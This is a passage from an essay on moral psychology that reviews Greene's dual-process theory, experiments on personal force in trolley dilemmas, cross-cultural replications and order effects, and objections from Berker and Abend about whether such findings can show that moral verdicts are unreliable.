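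In Greene's wider theory, quick emotional responses compete with slower, deliberate reasoning when people judge such cases. The emotional responses produce verdicts typical of deontology, such as that one must not push the stranger, while the reasoning produces verdicts typical of consequentialism, such as that saving five lives justifies pushing. Greene's *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* answers a reanalysis of the response times by citing a larger body of research, including a 2008 experiment in which a distracting task slowed people's consequentialist verdicts but not their deontological ones. Three laboratories also found that patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion were more willing to sacrifice one person for several.

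Berker notes that the distraction did not make consequentialist verdicts less common, and that some of the patients also had damage to areas involved in reasoning. The theory has better support than it had in 2001, but only a small part of that support comes from the original scans of 18 people.

The original way of sorting dilemmas has fared worse. The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a case in which five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. Someone can swing them to safety by pushing the turntable, but the turntable will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks pushing it is permissible, although the case meets all the criteria for a personal dilemma. Greene accepted that the criteria were wrong and looked for a better account of what bothers people about the footbridge case.

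### Hands, a pole and a trapdoor

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, gave people in public places in New York and Boston one version each of the footbridge story. In every version, Joe can save five railway workmen by making another workman, who is wearing a heavy backpack, fall in front of the trolley, but the versions differ in how he makes the workman fall. *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (Greene, 2010), circulated as work in progress, gives the percentages of people who found the act morally acceptable.

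| What Joe uses | Is he next to the workman? | Does he touch him? | Do his muscles supply the push? | People asked | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His hands | Yes | Yes | Yes | 154 | 31% |
| A pole | Yes | No | Yes | 72 | 33% |
| A trapdoor, with the switch on the bridge | Yes | No | No | 160 | 59% |
| A trapdoor, with the switch elsewhere | No | No | No | 82 | 63% |

Neither touch nor distance made a significant difference, but approval nearly doubled when Joe used a switch instead of a pole. Greene and colleagues attribute this difference to personal force, which an agent uses when the force that strikes the victim comes from the agent's own muscles.

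The effect of personal force remained after the experimenters accounted for how likely participants thought Joe's plan would be to succeed in real life, so doubts about whether pushing would work don't fully explain it. They also found the effect in a different story, in which someone saves five drowning swimmers by getting a passenger who can't swim off an overloaded speedboat. On a scale where 1 meant forbidden and 4 meant permissible, 91 volunteers gave an average rating of 2.3 both for pushing the passenger by hand and for pushing with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that the passenger falls off the back.

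In a further experiment, Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will divert the trolley, and a man is in his way. In one version, Joe collides with the man and knocks him to his death. In another, Joe has to push him aside. Both involve personal force, but people rated the push as significantly less acceptable than the collision, which they rated about as acceptable as killing someone by turning a trolley. Personal force seems to matter only when the agent uses it deliberately on the victim.

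This account is still incomplete. Greene's later chapter *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016) notes that people dislike firing even a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger is more like pressing a switch than like pushing. It is also unclear how personal force changes a verdict. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* points out that pushing might make people more reluctant to do harm, less inclined to save the larger number, or both.

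### Other countries and professional philosophers

In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues published a replication of these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, people in all 45 approved of the sacrifice more readily in the switch case than in the footbridge case. Personal force lowered approval in all three groups of countries that Bago and colleagues compared, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. Outside the Western group, their evidence did not settle whether this effect depends on intention.

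Other researchers have found the same general pattern in varying strength. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to three dilemmas. People ranked the sacrifices similarly everywhere, but were less willing to accept them in societies where friends and partners are hard to replace. *Free will and trolley dilemmas* (Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo, 2026) reports the usual pattern in three experiments with Venezuelan students, 88 in each. Students who had first read a passage against free will were less willing to turn the trolley. That result only just reached statistical significance in a small sample, so it needs repeating, whereas the effect of personal force has much stronger support.

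People's verdicts also depend on which story they read first. If they consider pushing the stranger before turning the trolley, they are more likely to judge the two acts alike. To test whether training in philosophy prevents this, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They found order effects of similar size in all three groups. The order of the stories even influenced which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. Neither this nor expertise on the specific issues in question reduced the effect.

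Although the order of two stories on a questionnaire seems obviously unable to affect whether it is right to turn a trolley, it may draw a reader's attention to something that might matter. Somebody who reads about the footbridge first may notice that turning the trolley also kills a person, and may give that death more weight than they otherwise would. To call this influence a distortion, we have to decide whether the reader is now giving the death too much weight or was giving it too little before.

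### From an influence to a doubt

In his notes, Greene uses the results on personal force in an argument about how far to trust our moral judgments:

1. People's verdicts on trolley cases respond strongly to personal force.
2. Personal force is irrelevant to whether these acts are acceptable.
3. So the verdicts respond to something irrelevant and are at least somewhat unreliable.

The experiments support the premise about what people respond to but not the premise about irrelevance, and Greene doesn't claim otherwise. He agrees that nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from scientific findings alone. He relies on the premise about irrelevance because almost everyone accepts it, whatever their moral theory.

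If personal force is irrelevant, it follows only that pushing the workman with a pole and using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. Someone might decide that both are acceptable because disgust at pushing had misled them, or that both are unacceptable because the switch had made it too easy to forget that they were approving of a killing.

Greene has a separate reason to fault the verdict against pushing. Consequentialists count the deaths, and the number is the same whether Joe uses a pole or a switch. Counting therefore can't explain why people judge the two versions differently, so the automatic emotional response must be responsible.

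This is good evidence about where the difference comes from, but weaker evidence that counting deaths gives the right answer, since a method can be free of one bad influence and still be wrong. Berker similarly objects that consequentialist thinking may overlook things that matter, such as the fact that the person who dies and the people who benefit are separate individuals. Consequentialists and their critics have long disagreed about whether this is a failure.

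### Berker's objection

Berker objects to the argument that we should distrust the verdict against pushing because emotion drives it. He replies that many philosophers regard emotions as a way of noticing what matters, so the argument needs some reason to think they are mistaken. The unreliability of quick emotional judgments in other subjects doesn't supply one. Psychologists can show that a shortcut in reasoning about probability is unreliable because they know the correct probabilities, but nobody has a similar list of correct answers for footbridge cases. Pointing out that the emotional response evolved doesn't help either, because the ability to compare numbers of deaths presumably evolved too.

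The argument from irrelevance avoids these problems, but in Berker's view the brain scans contribute nothing to it. The argument would be just as plausible without any reference to emotion, or if a single process in the brain produced all our moral verdicts. It depends on what the verdicts respond to and on whether that matters, and we decide whether it matters by thinking about morality.

Berker also warns that a factor may seem morally irrelevant under one description and relevant under another. Most people will agree that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills "up close". They are less likely to agree that it makes no difference whether someone creates a new threat to a person or diverts an existing one, yet that distinction was part of how Greene's team defined a personal dilemma in 2001. Until we know exactly which factor produces a verdict, we may be dismissing the verdict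 only because we have described the factor crudely.

### Greene's reply

Greene accepts that his argument depends on a moral premise but holds that the science still helps support its conclusion. He compares it with research showing that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. The research doesn't show that race ought to be irrelevant, so we must add that premise to conclude that some of these decisions are unfair. But somebody who already accepted the premise might have gone on trusting juries without the research.

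The research on personal force is useful for the same reason. People who reject pushing don't usually give Joe's use of his own muscles as their reason. Greene cites evidence that people often follow a pattern in their verdicts without knowing what it is, and they can't judge whether a factor matters if they don't know it is influencing them. Greene (2014) argues more fully in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* that moral psychology bears on ethics. In *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics*, Blumenthal-Barby summarises part of that argument as the claim that research shows how our moral judgments work and should make us less confident in some of them.

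Racial bias is an easy example because most people already condemn it. Greene also discusses Nick and Danielle, a half-brother and half-sister who met as adults and fell in love. He supposes that both have had operations that make pregnancy very unlikely. If our aversion to incest evolved because closely related parents are more likely to have children with genetic diseases, that danger is almost absent here. Greene adds the premise that a danger to our ancestors' children is irrelevant when the act causes no similar harm today. He concludes that we have no reason to think the couple are doing wrong, unless the act is harmful on the whole or someone can justify condemning it without relying on intuition. A critic could accept the whole evolutionary story and still deny that condemning the couple requires such a justification, because the story explains why people have the aversion, but whether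 they should discount it is a moral question.

Greene's argument about the role of experiments is stronger than Berker's. Berker allows that neuroscience can give us hints, and compares it to a friend who suggests trying a particular theorem. The suggestion may lead to a proof, but the proof doesn't depend on the friend. This analogy fits a brain scan that prompts someone to look for a factor, but not the comparison between the pole and the trapdoor, because anyone who loses confidence in a verdict because it responds to personal force needs evidence that it does. Greene and Berker disagree less about the role of brain scans than they seem to, since Greene says that the scans are one kind of support for his theory and that other kinds would do.

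Berker's warning about descriptions is harder to answer. Greene replies that the pole and nearby-switch cases are so closely matched that no morally relevant difference could remain. This is plausible if the only issue is whether Joe should make the workman fall. But participants may also have been thinking about what Joe is like. They may have seen someone who can shove a man to his death as more dangerous than someone who can press a switch, and they had only the words "morally acceptable" to express this. If so, personal force would be irrelevant to the question the experimenters meant to ask but relevant to the one some participants answered.

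Greene also looks for advice that would hold whichever moral standard is correct. He compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic settings work well for familiar scenes because their designers learned from past photographs. Our automatic moral responses likewise depend on trial and error, either our own or that of our teachers and ancestors, so we shouldn't expect them to handle a completely new kind of problem. His main example is poverty in distant countries. We feel obliged to save a child drowning in front of us but much less obliged to send money that would save a child far away.

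In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale (2020) criticises the notion of an unfamiliar problem, on which this advice depends. Trial and error raises another difficulty, because something has to count as an error, and in evolution the error was leaving fewer descendants. A response that natural selection shaped this way might be a poor guide to what is right, even when the problem is as old as humanity. Before we can say that our automatic responses usually serve us well in familiar cases, we need some view of what that means.

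### Verdicts and questions

Ana is wondering about a promise, whereas the participants in these experiments considered whether a stranger should kill someone. As Berker points out, deontology covers promises and lies as well as bodily harm, so it would be a mistake to generalize from cases of bodily harm to all deontological judgments.

The sociologist Gabriel Abend thinks most of this research is too narrow. *What the Science of Morality Doesn't Say about Morality* (Abend, 2014) describes the typical object of study as one person's clear verdict on whether an imaginary action is permissible, given at a particular moment in response to a prompt. Moral life also includes admiring people, urging a friend not to lie, trying to become more honest, and telling stories about one's past. We can't assume that these all work the same way as verdicts on trolley problems.

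Abend includes moral questions among the things that research on moral judgment leaves out. People sometimes ask themselves a moral question for years, and it may affect what they notice and worry about even if they never answer it. In a trolley experiment, the experimenter asks the question and chooses the words. Participants in the 2001 scans had to say whether actions were "appropriate", including whether it was appropriate to steer a turnip-harvesting machine towards the larger crop. Their answers show how they responded to that word in that setting, but not what they would have wanted to ask about the footbridge case or whether they would have used the word "appropriate".

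The experiments also remove most of the context. Abend suggests that participants may want to know who the man on the bridge is, and that some may not see the point of the question without knowing. Ana, by contrast, knows her friend, remembers what she promised, and will have to explain herself afterwards. Experimenters have good reason to remove such details, because they couldn't isolate the effect of a pole if every participant imagined a different man. Abend's criticism therefore doesn't refute the finding about personal force, but it makes the finding harder to use against judgments people make in their own lives, where different factors may influence them.

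### Whether the description already contains the judgment

An experiment can identify a factor that influences moral judgments, but someone has to judge whether that factor is morally relevant. The researchers might hope to find that judgment in Ana's description too. Suppose they run her program on the footbridge stories, and she rejects using the pole but accepts using the switch on the bridge. When they point out the difference, she says, "How he does it shouldn't matter." If they want to know only whether Ana considers personal force relevant, they can learn that from the description.

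Greene's argument works only if personal force is irrelevant, though, and Ana might be wrong about that. The researchers could test this opinion as they tested her verdicts. Perhaps she calls personal force irrelevant in a quiet office, but after watching a film of a man being pushed, she says that killing someone with your hands is a special kind of wrong. The researchers would then know that the film influences her opinion, but not whether it distorted her judgment or helped her see something. They could run the program again to get her opinion on that too, and then look for what influences that opinion.

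Berker noticed that brain scans would lead to the same regress. We could scan people while they judge whether a factor is relevant, then scan them again while they judge whether the influences on that judgment are relevant, and so on, without ever answering the moral question. With a complete description, the researchers could repeat this as often as they liked. Each time they would learn another fact about how Ana responds, and they could always ask whether that fact counted against her.

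Agreement among people doesn't end the regress either. If personal force affects verdicts all over the world, a defender of those verdicts could say it is part of what people mean by "acceptable". Greene could reply that people usually dismiss the influence once they know about it. But he would then be assuming that reflection has more authority than the influence, which is the same normative assumption the researchers made when Ana disowned the influence of the clothes.

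On Jackson's theory, the researchers could discover that personal force is morally irrelevant by finding that people would stop giving it weight after enough debate. But if Yablo's objection to that theory is sound, they would first have to judge which debates were reasonable, and that is itself a normative judgment.

In practice, people stop the regress by relying on a judgment they have not tested. Ana did this when she said the stranger's clothes shouldn't matter, and no outsider had to do it for her. She had little reason to go further, because she could think of nothing in favour of letting clothes decide. She would find it harder to stop if the researchers told her that she gives more weight to a promise when she can picture her friend waiting. Picturing the friend might be a distraction, or it might be how she understands what breaking the promise would do.
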